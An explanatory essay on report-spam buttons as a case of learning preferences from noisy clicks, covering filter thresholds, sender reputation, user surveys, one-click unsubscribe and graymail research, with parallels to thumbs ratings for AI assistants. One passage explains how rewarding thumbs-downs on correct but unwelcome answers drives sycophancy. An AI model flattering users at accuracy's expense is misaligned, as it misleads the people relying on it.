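# Report-spam buttons as a case study in learning preferences from noisy, strategic clicks

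## How a click becomes training data

A report-spam button in an email program lets a recipient mark a message as unwanted. A report-spam click moves the message to the spam folder and notifies the mail provider (the company that runs the mailbox) that the recipient considers it spam. Providers have trained spam filters on these clicks for more than two decades. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT now collect a similar click, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and OpenAI for one has trained on it. Both are forms of preference learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices or ratings in order to train a system. Email is a much older case, so what a system can learn from such quick judgments is better documented there.

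Report-spam buttons became common in the early 2000s. America Online, which then had about 27 million U.S. members, introduced one with its AOL 8.0 software in October 2002. Members pressed it 200,000 times a day at first, 2 million times a day by December and 4.1 million times a day by February, according to Internet News' *AOL Claims Progress in Spam War* (2003). AOL later put the daily count at 11 million for November 2003 and 2.2 million for November 2004. The company took the drop as a sign of better filtering, but eWeek's *Could We Actually Be Winning the Spam War?* noted that AOL was also reportedly losing members.

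Companies differed from the start over whose filter a click should train. AOL blocked the reported address from the reporting member's mailbox and also collected complaints centrally to find spammers. The "junk mail" button in Microsoft's MSN 8 adjusted only the user's own junk filter. A global filter classifies a message the same way for every recipient, while a personal filter also takes into account who receives it. A click in Gmail today can affect both the user's mailbox and everyone else's.

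### From press to label

When a Gmail user reports a fake invoice as spam, the message goes to the Spam folder, where Gmail deletes it after 30 days. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, Google also receives a copy, which it may analyze to protect other users, and later mail from the same sender may go straight to this user's Spam folder. The user can undo the report with the "Not spam" button. According to Farley's *Ask a nerd* (2026), someone who reads Gmail through Apple Mail and moves a message to junk there trains both Apple's on-device filter and the Gmail account's filter, but may never trigger a formal complaint to the sender.

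The copy becomes a training example once the provider labels it "spam" or "good", the answer the filter should learn to give. A report labels the message "spam" and a press of "Not spam" labels it "good", but most mail gets neither. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007), a short account from inside Google, explained that users label only the filter's mistakes, so engineers had to pick the remaining examples by rules of thumb. If they had counted every unreported message as good, a new spam campaign that most recipients ignored would have entered training with the wrong label.

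### Scores and thresholds

What a filter computes for a message is usually a score. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, a review of the research up to that time, calls such a filter a soft classifier. Comparing the score with a fixed threshold turns it into a hard classifier, which only answers yes or no. If c(m) is the score of message m and t is the threshold, the message goes to the spam folder when c(m) > t and to the inbox otherwise. Take ten messages with made-up scores from 0 (surely good) to 1 (surely spam):

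| Message | Score | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Fake bank alert | 0.99 | spam |
| Pill advertisement | 0.97 | spam |
| Letter promising an inheritance | 0.92 | spam |
| Job offer from an unfamiliar address | 0.81 | good |
| Dubious investment tip | 0.74 | spam |
| Airline ticket receipt | 0.55 | good |
| Fake invoice | 0.42 | spam |
| Plumber's real invoice | 0.30 | good |
| Question from a colleague | 0.08 | good |
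| Note from a sister | 0.02 | good |

With the threshold at 0.9, the filter moves the top three messages but leaves two spam messages, the investment tip and the fake invoice, in the inbox. These are false negatives. At 0.4 it catches all five spam messages but also treats two good messages, the job offer and the ticket receipt, as spam. These are false positives. At 0.7 it makes one error of each kind. The filter gets eight messages out of ten right at all three settings, so a provider cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Cormack therefore measures two rates separately, the share of good mail treated as spam and the share of spam that gets through. As the threshold comes down, the first rises from 0 to 20 to 40 percent and the second falls from 40 to 20 to 0 percent.

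The choice depends on how much harm each error does. A spam message in the inbox takes a glance and perhaps a click to deal with. The job offer in the spam folder may mean a lost job, because people check that folder irregularly or never. If losing a good message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam one, the errors at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 2, 11 and 20 units, and a sensible provider picks 0.9 and accepts some spam. In practice, the harm varies from message to message. Cormack observes that a traveler will notice a missing ticket receipt and look for it, but a spouse's "come home right away" is useless if found a day late. With phishing (mail that tricks people into giving up passwords or money), delivery can be the worse error, since one message may do serious harm, and Taylor and colleagues suggested targeting it more aggressively for that reason.

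A cautious threshold also makes the button more important. The provider knowingly lets some spam through, and recipients are the ones who see it.

### Retraining the filter

Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. As long as the job offer scores higher than the fake invoice, no threshold can classify both correctly. In the example, 3 of the 25 possible pairs of one spam and one good message are in the wrong order. Cormack gives a typical figure of about one pair in a thousand, or fewer, for real filters of the time. Correcting the order requires changing the scores, and the filter needs labels to do that.

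Google's engineers named logistic regression as one ingredient of their rule-learning system. In its textbook form, each feature of a message, such as a phrase, a link or a sending domain, has a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the features present to get a sum z, then converts z into a score p between 0 and 1 using the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When the message is given a label y (1 for spam, 0 for good), training adds a fixed fraction of y − p, the gap between label and score, to each of those weights.

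The fake invoice scored 0.42, so the gap is 0.58. If the message has four features and the fraction is one half, each weight rises by 0.29, and an identical message would now score 0.70. A second report raises the score to 0.81, and the fifth raises it to 0.91, past the threshold. In a filter with millions of users, a single click would change the weights far less. But at any scale, the reports also raise the score of the plumber's honest invoice, because it shares some of those features. A "good" label on the plumber's message would pull the shared weights back down.

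Providers can retrain their filters after every message or in periodic batches. Batches suit heavy computation, but Taylor and colleagues saw phishing campaigns change their source and content by the hour. They concluded that a filter has to learn quickly from relatively few examples.

### The sender's reputation

The click also counts against whoever sent the message. Taylor and colleagues described how Google kept running totals of spam and good mail for each source, meaning an IP address (the numerical address of the sending machine) or a domain (the name after the @ sign). Users' clicks and the filter's automatic verdicts both fed these totals. Google computed a reputation score from them and immediately sent mail from sources with very low scores to spam.

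*Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a reader's summary of an earlier Google paper, gives rough numbers for sender reputation, which ran from 0 percent (all spam) to 100 percent (all good). Gmail treated all mail from senders below perhaps 5 percent as spam, accepted all mail from senders above perhaps 80 percent, and ran a statistical filter only on mail from senders in between. Most senders were near one end or the other, so the wording of a particular message hardly mattered for them, and a report against one newsletter could affect the next one whatever it contained.

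Sender reputation still matters a great deal. Microsoft told senders in July 2026 that delivery to Outlook.com depends on it. Google tracks a complaint rate, the share of a sender's delivered messages that recipients report as spam, and wants bulk senders to keep it below 0.1 percent. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, more reports make the sender's future mail more likely to land in spam. The rate shown in Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* covers only messages that reached the inboxes of "engaged" recipients.

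Spam reports are one of several inputs to Gmail's filters. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the characteristics of the IP address and domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated its mail (proved that it really comes from the stated domain), and user input, which includes signs that people want a sender's mail as well as reports against it. In its advice to senders, Google also takes into account whether recipients open or interact with their messages. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes two newer models. One is a language model that Google trained on phishing, malware and spam, and it reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam per day than before. The other weighs hundreds of threat signals when a message looks risky. A report may therefore serve partly as a tip for another model to check, as well as a label that training accepts as correct.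 Google does not publish the weight of each signal. Spammers regularly test whether their messages arrive, as Taylor and colleagues noted, and a visible score would help them evade the filters.

### Telling the sender

The sender may also learn of the click through a complaint feedback loop, a service by which a mail provider tells senders about reports against their mail. *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations* (Falk, 2011) describes how the provider feeds each complaint into its spam filter's rules and also sends a standardized report to whoever has registered to receive complaints about that sender. The report goes out almost at once, and no human reviews it. The sender can then take the person who complained off the list or write less often. If the sender ignores the reports, the provider may treat them as sufficient warning and start blocking the mail.

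How much the sender learns varies. The kind of feedback loop that M3AAWG, the industry's anti-abuse working group, classifies as traditional passes on the full message and identifies the person who complained, while Gmail supplies only aggregate counts. Microsoft reduced the detail in its complaint reports in early 2026. They now all follow the standard format, according to Spam Resource's *January 2026 Microsoft SNDS Updates (So far)* (2026), and include the message's headers but no longer its body, according to emailexpert's *Microsoft Overhauls SNDS & JMRP Postmaster Tools, What to Fix*. When a report includes the recipient's address, reputable newsletter platforms automatically remove it from the list, Farley writes. Reporting a newsletter can therefore have much the same result for the recipient as unsubscribing.

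### From a thumbs rating to a changed assistant

Like a spam report, a thumbs rating (a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an assistant's answer) attaches a judgment to a piece of text. The later steps differ because a spam filter only has to sort messages, while an assistant has to write answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model writes answers to a prompt, and developers score them with a set of reward signals and update the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

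A thumbs rating applies to one past answer, but reinforcement learning needs ratings for new answers that no user has seen. The usual solution is a reward model, which developers train to predict human approval and then use to score the assistant's answers during training. It learns from stored answers and their ratings which kinds of answer drew a thumbs-up, then estimates the chance of one for any new answer. In this respect it resembles a spam filter, which also predicts a click from a text. Developers can also use the ratings as a direct reward signal, without a reward model, making an answer more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down. OpenAI did not specify which method it used when it added thumbs data to the reward signals for its April 2025 GPT-4o update.

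The outcome of training depends on how much weight each signal gets, as well as on the signals themselves. Suppose a terse answer scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for predicted approval, and a chattier one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has 80 percent of the weight, the terse answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. With equal weights, the chatty one wins by 0.75 to 0.60, and training then pushes the assistant toward chattiness for everybody, including people who have never rated anything. OpenAI also uses thumbs ratings later, in small trials that compare a new model with the old one, to help decide whether to release it.

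### What the click leaves open

Falk's document defines spam as "any message that the Recipient chooses to complain about", whatever the sender intended. That definition is enough to run a feedback loop but not to learn what people want, because a fake invoice and a newsletter that somebody signed up for and forgot produce the same label. A click alone doesn't show what the person meant by it, whether other recipients of the same message would agree, as a global filter has to assume, or whether the same person would give the same answer next week. The labels also depend on who clicks at all. Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, approached this problem by asking a panel of volunteers to label randomly chosen messages of their own. Because a good deal of money depends on where a message lands, some people will press the button, or try to keep others from pressing it, to influence where it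 goes.

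## What people mean when they report spam

Someone who presses the report-spam button may mean at least four different things. A fake bank alert is fraudulent, and nobody asked for it. A shop's weekly offers may come from a list that the recipient joined on purpose and has since lost interest in. Another customer wants to leave that list and takes the button for the way out. A fourth would be happy to keep hearing from the shop if the offers were better. The provider gets the same label, "spam", from all of them, although each would need a different response:

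| What the person means | What would help that person | What a global filter should learn |
|---|---|---|
| "This is fraudulent or unsolicited" | Block this message and similar ones | The message is spam |
| "I no longer want this" | Keep the mail out of this inbox | Very little |
| "Take me off the list" | Get the sender to stop | Nothing about the content |
| "Send me something better" | Tell the sender what was wrong | Nothing, since more mail is welcome |

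### Two definitions of spam

Researchers who test filters need a correct answer for every message, so they cannot leave the definition of spam to each recipient. In 2005 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups try out their software on shared data, tested 53 spam filters. For that test, Cormack and Lynam (2005), in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, define spam as unsolicited, unwanted email sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship with the recipient. Their slides, *Overview of the TREC 2005 Spam Track* (2005), add that spam is not "whatever the user thinks is spam". Falk's definition is close to the opposite, because it leaves the decision entirely to the recipient.

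Only the first of the four meanings in the table fits the TREC definition, and it fits imperfectly. Cormack later dropped the word "unsolicited", because much unsolicited mail is not spam, but he kept the requirement that the sender be indiscriminate. A fraudulent message written for one chosen victim therefore doesn't count as spam in his review, even if it contains a virus. The victim would still report it, and the provider would want the report.

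The TREC definition was also hard to apply. For their public collection, Cormack and Lynam started with about 43,000 Enron emails that a federal investigation had made public. They first labeled many betting-pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, then changed those labels to "good". The text of a message often did not show whether the recipient had a relationship with the sender. To judge a newsletter, they wanted to see who else had received it, so they built a search tool to look for such evidence. Recipients usually have an advantage because they may remember signing up. A click can therefore provide information that is not in the message, as long as the recipient uses the button to report the lack of a relationship with the sender and not something else.

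### The 2008 survey

The best-known attempt to find out what people do mean came from the marketing industry. Q Interactive, an email marketing provider, ran it jointly with MarketingSherpa, a research firm for marketers. They carried it out in late 2007, among people who had recently pressed the button at AOL, MSN or Yahoo, according to MarketingSherpa's *New Chart* (2008). Tornquist and McAtee (2008), in *Sherpa's Email Marketing Presentation 2008*, put the sample at 2,937 consumers, including a control group. These are the main results, as given in MediaPost's *ISPs Need To Overhaul Spam Reporting System* and The Wise Marketer's *Time for marketers to fix the 'report spam' button?*:

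| Subject | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as spam, even from a known sender | Mail that is "just not interesting to me" | 56% |
| | Mail that comes too often | 50% |
| | Mail that was once useful but no longer is | 31% |
| Why they had reported mail | It was not of interest | 41% |
| | Too much mail from that sender | 25% |
| What they think the button does | Filters all mail from that sender | 56% |
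| | Takes them off the list | 47% |
| | Tells the sender to "do a better job" | 21% |
| How they use it | In place of the unsubscribe link | 43% |
| | To leave lists they do not consider spam | 21% |

People could choose several answers, so the shares overlap, but they still show two different kinds of report. Most of the "misuse" that the marketers complained of is a disagreement over what "spam" means. Someone who thinks dull mail is spam and reports it is giving an honest answer. The 21 percent who used the button to leave lists they did not consider spam were giving an answer they thought was false.

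Another 21 percent expected the sender to learn from the report and write something better. Arend Henderson, Q Interactive's chief analytics officer, pointed out that a responsible marketer who hears of such a complaint has to stop writing to that person altogether.

Q Interactive had an interest in the results, since spam reports reduce the delivery of the mail it sells. It called the filtering system broken and asked providers to replace the button with an "unsubscribe" button and an "undesired" button. Word to the Wise's *Report spam button broken* (2008), a reply from an email delivery consultant, accepted the numbers but argued that providers were right to block mail their users said they did not want. A company that advertises by post can annoy 100 people to make one sale, because those people have no easy way to answer back. The button gives email users a way to do so, and the consultant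 saw no reason for providers to take it away.

That answers the marketers well, but it assumes a report means "I don't want this". It does not account for people who were hoping for better mail, or show that one person's boredom should count against a newsletter in somebody else's inbox.

McAtee believed that the figures on what counts as spam came only from people who had recently reported spam, so they do not describe email users in general. He added that the control group's attitudes were not very different. The people who pressed the button differed mainly in having more experience online.

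### Other surveys of the time

The Email Sender and Provider Coalition, a trade group for companies that send bulk mail, had the polling firm Ipsos survey 2,252 U.S. internet users in December 2006. According to ClickZ's *Consumers Are Savvier Spam Defenders Than Previously Thought*, people used the button to unsubscribe for only 20 percent of the messages studied. The coalition had assumed that large numbers of people used it this way, so the finding is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. It is also compatible with the 43 percent in the later survey, which counted people rather than messages. A person may use the button to leave one list and report a dozen real spam messages in the same month.

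The Ipsos survey also suggests that people who report spam may not be judging the whole message. Four out of five people deleted or reported suspected spam before opening it. Almost 80 percent used the button when they did not know the sender, according to The Email Diva's *Important New Research*. People who click this way are judging the sender's name and the subject line, but a filter trained on their clicks applies the label to the whole message.

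Epsilon, another marketing company, asked more directly what people thought the button did. Its *Email and Spam 2007* (2007) describes a telephone survey from February 2007 in which 30 percent of home email users had reported spam, and 65 percent of those users agreed that they were unsubscribing when they clicked. Only 119 people answered that question, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, which may partly explain why the share is higher than the 47 percent in the Q Interactive survey.

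Few people seem to have known that their reports affected anyone else. In a survey by the email marketing company Silverpop, more than eight in ten respondents didn't know that a report could keep a sender's mail from people who wanted it, according to Chief Marketer's *Consumers Don't Care if You're Blocked*. A global filter uses each report as advice about other people's mail, but someone who doesn't know this can hardly have meant it that way.

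### What people say and what they do

More recent figures also come from companies with a commercial interest. ZeroBounce, which checks mailing lists for businesses, published a consumer survey in 2025. In *New ZeroBounce Survey*, Leslie reports that 80 percent of respondents said they marked messages as spam based on appearance alone, and 47 percent said they reported mail they had not explicitly agreed to receive.

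Clean Email, which sells an inbox-tidying tool, looked at behavior instead. It analyzed up to 500,000 messages belonging to 10,292 randomly chosen active users. The companies whose mail these users most often marked as spam included Tinder, LinkedIn, Uber One, McDonald's and Nintendo, according to Decision Marketing's *Top brands face boycott over aggressive email practices*. The ranking doesn't support the article's conclusion that legitimate brands, not scammers, are the main threat to the inbox. A company that writes to many millions of people will collect many reports even if only a tiny share of them object, while scammers keep changing their names and filters catch most of their mail before anyone can report it. People who pay for help with a crowded inbox are probably also less patient with newsletters than most. The data do show that people report well-known companies, as they had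 told pollsters in 2007.

People report uninteresting mail as spam far less often than the surveys might suggest. Google tells bulk senders never to let their complaint rate reach 0.3 percent, or three reports per thousand messages. If the 56 percent who consider uninteresting mail to be spam reported it every time, a dull newsletter would get hundreds of reports per thousand. Most people evidently delete such mail or ignore it. The surveys are therefore useful for listing what people may mean by a spam report, but they are poor evidence of how often people mean each thing.

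### A newsletter with no visible exit

Suppose a woman signed up for a gardening newsletter three years ago and has since given up her garden. She can't find the unsubscribe link, so she reports the newsletter as spam. Her label is wrong under the TREC definition, because she asked for the mail, but right under Falk's, because she complained. Neither definition settles how the provider should use the label, which may affect her own filter, everyone's filter and the sender's reputation.

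The label is correct for her own mailbox, because later issues will go to the spam folder, which is more or less what she wanted. But she may wrongly believe that she has also left the list. Around the time of the 2008 survey, a columnist reported a test message in Gmail and got the notice "We'll attempt to unsubscribe you from these e-mails." The columnist explained in ClickZ's *Survey Highlights E-mail Feedback-Loop Woes* that Gmail had no feedback loop at the time, so the sender would never hear of the complaint and would keep mailing her, assuming she was a satisfied reader.

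The label is wrong for the other subscribers, and a few such labels can do damage. If the newsletter reaches 10,000 inboxes and thirty readers report one issue because they cannot find the unsubscribe link, the complaint rate is 0.3 percent. Google warns that the harm to delivery gets worse at that level. The next issue may then land in the spam folders of the other 9,970 readers, although none of the thirty wanted that. The risk was greater at AOL in 2007 because, according to Tornquist, AOL judged a sender's reputation almost entirely by complaints.

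The label is a fair judgment of the sender. A company that hides its unsubscribe link keeps people on its list against their will, and a worse reputation is a reasonable penalty for that. But if the provider also trains its filter on the wording, it will raise the spam scores of other gardening newsletters, including those with a clear unsubscribe link, as happened with the plumber's invoice. The provider could avoid this if it knew why she had clicked.

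### A separate way out

One remedy is to give people an unsubscribe button separate from the report-spam button. In the Ipsos survey, 90 percent of people said they would like one in their email program, and 80 percent wanted a button for reporting fraud. The unsubscribe links inside messages did not always help. Burstein, an editor at MarketingSherpa, wrote in 2015 that only 62 percent of organizations offered an easy way to unsubscribe, and argued that most people take whichever route is easiest.

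A technical problem made it hard to offer a reliable unsubscribe button. Senders could already put an unsubscribe address in a message's header, which mail programs read and people normally do not see. But anti-spam software often opens every address in a header to check it, and senders could not tell these visits from real requests. To avoid removing people by accident, senders added a confirmation page, so leaving the list took more than one click.

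The standard known as RFC 8058 solves this. Levine and Herkula (2017), in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers*, describe how it works:

1. The sender puts two lines in the header. One contains a web address that identifies both the recipient and the list, and the other states that the address accepts one-click requests.
2. The sender adds a digital signature that covers both lines, so that the provider can check who vouches for them.
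3. When the recipient agrees to unsubscribe, the provider sends a POST request to that address. POST is the type of web request that submits a form. Scanning software normally sends a GET request, which only fetches a page.
4. The sender removes the recipient without asking anything further.

The unsubscribe address should also contain a hard-to-forge code. Otherwise a spammer could copy a rival list's address into their own spam, and people who reported the spam might unknowingly unsubscribe from the rival's list.

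That attack is possible because the standard does not fully separate the two actions. Levine and Herkula observe that users "do not make a clear distinction between unsubscription and junk", and they allow a provider either to send an unsubscribe request whenever someone reports a message or to let the user choose between the two actions. Combining the actions would have suited the woman with the gardening newsletter, because it would have taken her off the list even though she pressed the "wrong" button. But the provider would still not know whether she considered the newsletter spam, and would get a cleaner label only by letting her choose.

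Google rules that took effect in February 2024 require anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to offer one-click unsubscribing in their marketing mail. Receipts, password resets and similar messages are exempt. Senders that already had an unsubscribe link got until June 1, 2024 to add the one-click version, and Google expects senders to carry out each request within 48 hours. Gmail does not reject marketing mail just because it lacks the feature, but the sender can no longer get Google's help with delivery problems. Gmail shows its own unsubscribe button beside the sender's name only if the message passes automated checks.

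It is less clear whether this has changed what people report. Google says recipients are more likely to report unwanted mail as spam when it lacks one-click unsubscribe, but gives no figures. Salesforce, which sells email marketing software, expects unsubscribe rates to stay high while Gmail and Yahoo introduce pages where users can manage all their subscriptions. High rates could mean that people are unsubscribing instead of reporting or, more simply, that they are leaving lists they used to ignore. Distinguishing between these explanations would require complaint rates for the same senders before and after they adopted one-click unsubscribe, and for similar senders that did not adopt it.

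### What a thumbs-down mixes together

A thumbs-down on an assistant's answer is ambiguous in much the same way. Suppose a man asks whether he can deduct the cost of driving to work from his taxes. The assistant replies that such costs are generally not deductible, declines to work out his tax bill, and adds three paragraphs about keeping good records. He presses thumbs-down. He might mean any of the following:

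- **The answer is wrong.** He lives in Germany, where commuters can claim a deduction, and the assistant assumed U.S. rules. It should have asked.
- **The assistant refused.** He wanted the calculation and saw no reason why he couldn't have it.
- **The tone is bad.** The answer was correct, but he did not want a lecture.
- **The truth is unwelcome.** He lives in the United States, the answer was correct, and he had hoped for a different one.

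If developers use the click as a reward signal, it makes the same answer less likely whichever of the four meanings he intended. That helps if the answer was wrong. If he disliked the lecture, changing his own settings would be better than shortening answers for people who like detail, just as unsubscribing one reader is better than blocking a newsletter for everyone. If he only disliked the truth, the assistant becomes slightly less likely to give a correct answer to the next person who asks. This is one route to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

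Asking for a reason after the click would help with some of this. Users can easily say that the assistant refused or that the answer was too long, and they have little reason to get this wrong. It is harder to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones that users dislike, because someone convinced that he can deduct his commute will sincerely choose "incorrect". The developer has to check the answer against the tax rules of the right country, much as Cormack and Lynam had to search the Enron mail for signs of a subscription before they could label a newsletter.

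## When recipients disagree about the same message

Even if everyone meant the same thing by a spam report, their labels would still conflict. Suppose a garden center emails its spring catalog to everyone who bought something last year. One customer is glad to get it, and another considers it spam. Both know what they received and label it honestly, so neither label is a mistake. A global filter has to treat the catalog the same way for both, so it will be wrong for one of them.

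People agree about some kinds of mail much more than others. In a 2003 national survey, 92 percent of email users said unsolicited commercial mail from an unknown sender is spam, according to Pew Research Center's *Spam*. Only 32 percent said the same of unsolicited commercial mail from a sender they had already done business with.

### What counts as graymail

*Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007), by the Microsoft researchers Yih, McCann and Kołcz, defines graymail as messages that "could reasonably be considered either spam or good". The correct label for ordinary mail depends only on the message, but for graymail it also depends on the recipient. The same catalog can be good for one customer and spam for another, so a label is an error only if it is wrong for the person who gave it.

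Conflicting labels do not prove that a message is graymail, because some of the disagreement may not be reasonable. If nineteen people report a fake bank alert and one marks it "good" because he believed it, he has made a mistake. *Shades of Gray* (Isacenkova and Balzarotti, 2014) found signs that such mistakes are common. The paper uses "gray" differently, for messages that a filter cannot confidently classify, and it studied mail that one filter had quarantined for that reason. In campaigns where recipients took action, they approved an average of 2.9 messages per commercial campaign and 2.25 per scam or phishing campaign. A provider that attributed every mixed label to taste would therefore treat some scams as a matter of preference.

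### Finding the messages people disagree about

Yih and colleagues had a large collection of messages with the labels "spam" and "good", but none with the label "gray". They tried four ways of finding graymail without it:

| Method | Sign that a message is gray | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain filter | A spam filter gives it a score near 0.5 | Cleverly disguised spam also gets such scores |
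| Disagreeing filters | Ten filters, each trained on a different part of the data, give it different scores | The filters may disagree where people do not |
| Mixed sender | Recipients labeled 20 to 80 percent of the mail from that network address as spam | Some senders, such as forwarding services, pass on both obvious spam and good mail |
| Mixed campaign | Recipients labeled 20 to 80 percent of nearly identical messages as spam | It misses small campaigns |

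A campaign here means a batch of nearly identical messages sent at about the same time. The researchers found campaigns by computing a short fingerprint from each message's words and grouping messages with matching fingerprints. They then used the mixed senders and mixed campaigns as training examples for a graymail detector that could classify a new message by its words alone.

The training data were 800,000 messages labeled by Hotmail's volunteer panel. To test the detectors, Yih and colleagues read another 418 messages and judged 163 of them to be gray. The detector trained on mixed campaigns was the most precise, meaning that it had the highest share of truly gray messages among those it flagged. The ten filters did better only when the aim was to find more than about 82 percent of all graymail, which also produced more false alarms.

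Mixed campaigns probably worked best because they come closest to the definition. When several people label the same message differently, the difference must come from the people, not the text. An uncertain score, by contrast, may only mean that the filter has not seen enough similar mail. The test was small, though, and relied on the researchers' own opinion of what other people might reasonably disagree about.

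The detector was imperfect but still somewhat useful. The researchers trained one spam filter on the mail the detector classified as gray and another on the rest, then sent each new message to the appropriate filter. At low false-positive rates, this reduced the spam that got through by roughly 2 to 6 percent. But both filters were still global, so they could not classify the same message differently for the two garden center customers.

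### How much mail is gray

A year later, Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, measured how common the problem was. Among 2.67 million messages that the Hotmail panel had labeled in April and May 2007, they found 41,068 campaigns of at least five messages. These campaigns contained 848,153 messages, or 31.7 percent of the collection.

Most campaign messages, 66.8 percent, belonged to campaigns with at least one dissenter. Another 28.6 percent belonged to campaigns that everyone labeled "spam", and only 4.6 percent to campaigns that everyone labeled "good". If every campaign with a dissenter counts as gray, graymail made up 21.2 percent of all the mail in the collection. If only campaigns with 20 to 80 percent spam labels count, the figure falls to 8.1 percent.

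Neither cut-off separates disagreement from error. Under the broad definition, one mistake in a campaign of a hundred messages makes the whole campaign gray. The narrow definition excludes a newsletter that 15 percent of its readers sincerely regard as spam. Both figures also leave out graymail from campaigns too small to appear in the sample, so Chang and colleagues thought the true share could be higher.

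### Changing the answer key

One way to deal with conflicting labels is to treat the minority as mistaken. Chang and colleagues tried this by "cleaning" the data, giving every message in a campaign the label that most of its recipients had chosen. They trained a filter on 184,337 campaign messages and tested it on 50,841 later ones. They compared the results of cleaning the training labels, the test labels, both or neither.

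Cleaning the training labels consistently helped, but only slightly. Cleaning the test labels made the filter look much better, especially on clearly gray campaigns. For example, if 17 recipients of a 20-message campaign call it good and 3 call it spam, a filter that delivers all 20 messages gets 17 right. Cleaning changes the 3 spam labels to "good", so the same filter gets a perfect score even though three people still have unwanted mail in their inboxes.

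Any global filter makes at least 3 errors on the 20-message campaign. Delivering every message produces 3 false negatives, and blocking them all produces 17 false positives. In general, if s out of n recipients consider a campaign spam, a filter that gives everyone the same verdict makes at least s or n − s errors, whichever is smaller. Better training cannot lower that minimum.

In practice, the minority sometimes gets its way. Suppose again that losing a good message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam message, and that 17 of the 20 recipients now call the campaign spam. Delivering it does 17 units of harm and blocking it does 30, so a cautious provider delivers it and 17 people get unwanted mail. The provider would block the campaign only if at least 19 of the 20 called it spam. This helps explain why, in an internal study that Chang and colleagues mention, graymail accounted for at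 least 9 percent of the spam that got past a cautious filter.

### A doubtful error floor

Chang and colleagues added up the unavoidable errors across all campaigns and reported 23,749 false positives and 17,319 false negatives, together 1.54 percent of the messages in the collection. That would be the lowest error rate a global filter could reach, even with perfect knowledge of how people vote.

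This figure seems to be wrong. The two numbers add up to 41,068, exactly the number of campaigns. The total is also too small to fit the paper's other results. Campaigns with 20 to 80 percent spam labels held 25.4 percent of the 848,153 campaign messages, or about 215,000. At least a fifth of those messages went to people who disagreed with the majority, so these campaigns alone would produce about 43,000 errors. Dissenters in more one-sided campaigns would add to that number.

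The researchers may have counted campaigns with a "spam" majority and campaigns with a "good" majority, instead of the outvoted messages within them. In any case, the true floor must be higher than 1.54 percent. If 35 percent of recipients were in the minority in the average gray campaign, those campaigns alone would produce about 75,000 errors, or 2.8 percent of all mail. Correcting the figure therefore strengthens the argument for taking the recipient into account.

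### A threshold for each person

Chang and colleagues wanted a personal filter that used few enough resources for a service with hundreds of millions of accounts. They kept one global filter for message content and adjusted its threshold for each recipient. The filter is stricter for people who label more of their mail as spam.

The method starts by estimating what share of a person's mail is spam. If n is the number of messages that the person received during training, s the number they labeled "spam" and P the share of spam in everyone's mail, the estimate for that person is

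P_u = (s + P) / (n + 1)

The added P and 1 pull the estimate slightly toward the average, which matters only for people with few labels. Someone with no labels at all simply gets P. The personal threshold is then

t_u = t + log(P / (1 − P)) − log(P_u / (1 − P_u))

where t is the normal threshold. Both thresholds apply to the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam, judging by its content.

Suppose half of all mail is spam and the normal threshold is a 70 percent chance of spam. Ann has labeled 8 of her 10 messages "spam", so her estimated spam rate is 8.5/11, or 77 percent, and her threshold falls to 41 percent. Ben has labeled 2 of his 10 messages "spam", so his threshold rises to 89 percent. A newsletter that the global filter gives a 50 percent chance of being spam goes to Ann's spam folder and Ben's inbox.

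To test this, the researchers had to recognize probable graymail before anyone had labeled it. They used mail from "mixed senders", machines for which 20 to 80 percent of the labels on earlier messages were spam. The test covered almost 1.9 million such messages to 197,183 people. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the global filter caught 38.2 percent of the spam, and personal thresholds raised that to 60.8 percent.

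That is a large gain from a single number per person, although losing one good message in ten would be unacceptable for ordinary mail. The result also depends on having a label for every training message, which the provider has for panel members but not for most users.

However, a single number cannot represent someone who hates shopping offers and loves political newsletters, because it makes the filter stricter or more lenient about everything. It also mixes up a person's preferences with how much spam they receive. If Ann's address has leaked to spammers, most of her mail really is spam, and the method will treat her as someone who dislikes newsletters.

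### Shared and personal weights

A filter trained separately for each person could learn such differences if that person labels enough messages. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh (2009) followed one person's mail for nine months. A commercial webmail filter missed 0.81 percent of the spam. A personal filter that prompted the recipient to label 1.4 percent of the messages missed 0.04 percent of the spam, at the same false positive rate.

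The recipient's answers accounted for little of this improvement. Cormack and Mojdeh also trained a personal filter using only the webmail filter's verdicts on the same mail, and it missed 0.07 percent. Most of the benefit seems to have come from learning what this person's mail normally looked like. A personal filter can therefore outperform a global one with little information about its owner's preferences.

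Most people label too few messages to train a filter of their own. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers working with Yahoo combined a shared filter with personal ones. Each word has one weight that everyone shares and another that belongs to the recipient. The filter adds both sets of weights to score a message. If Barney likes messages about Viagra and almost nobody else does, the shared weight for "viagra" points toward spam and Barney's personal weight cancels it out.

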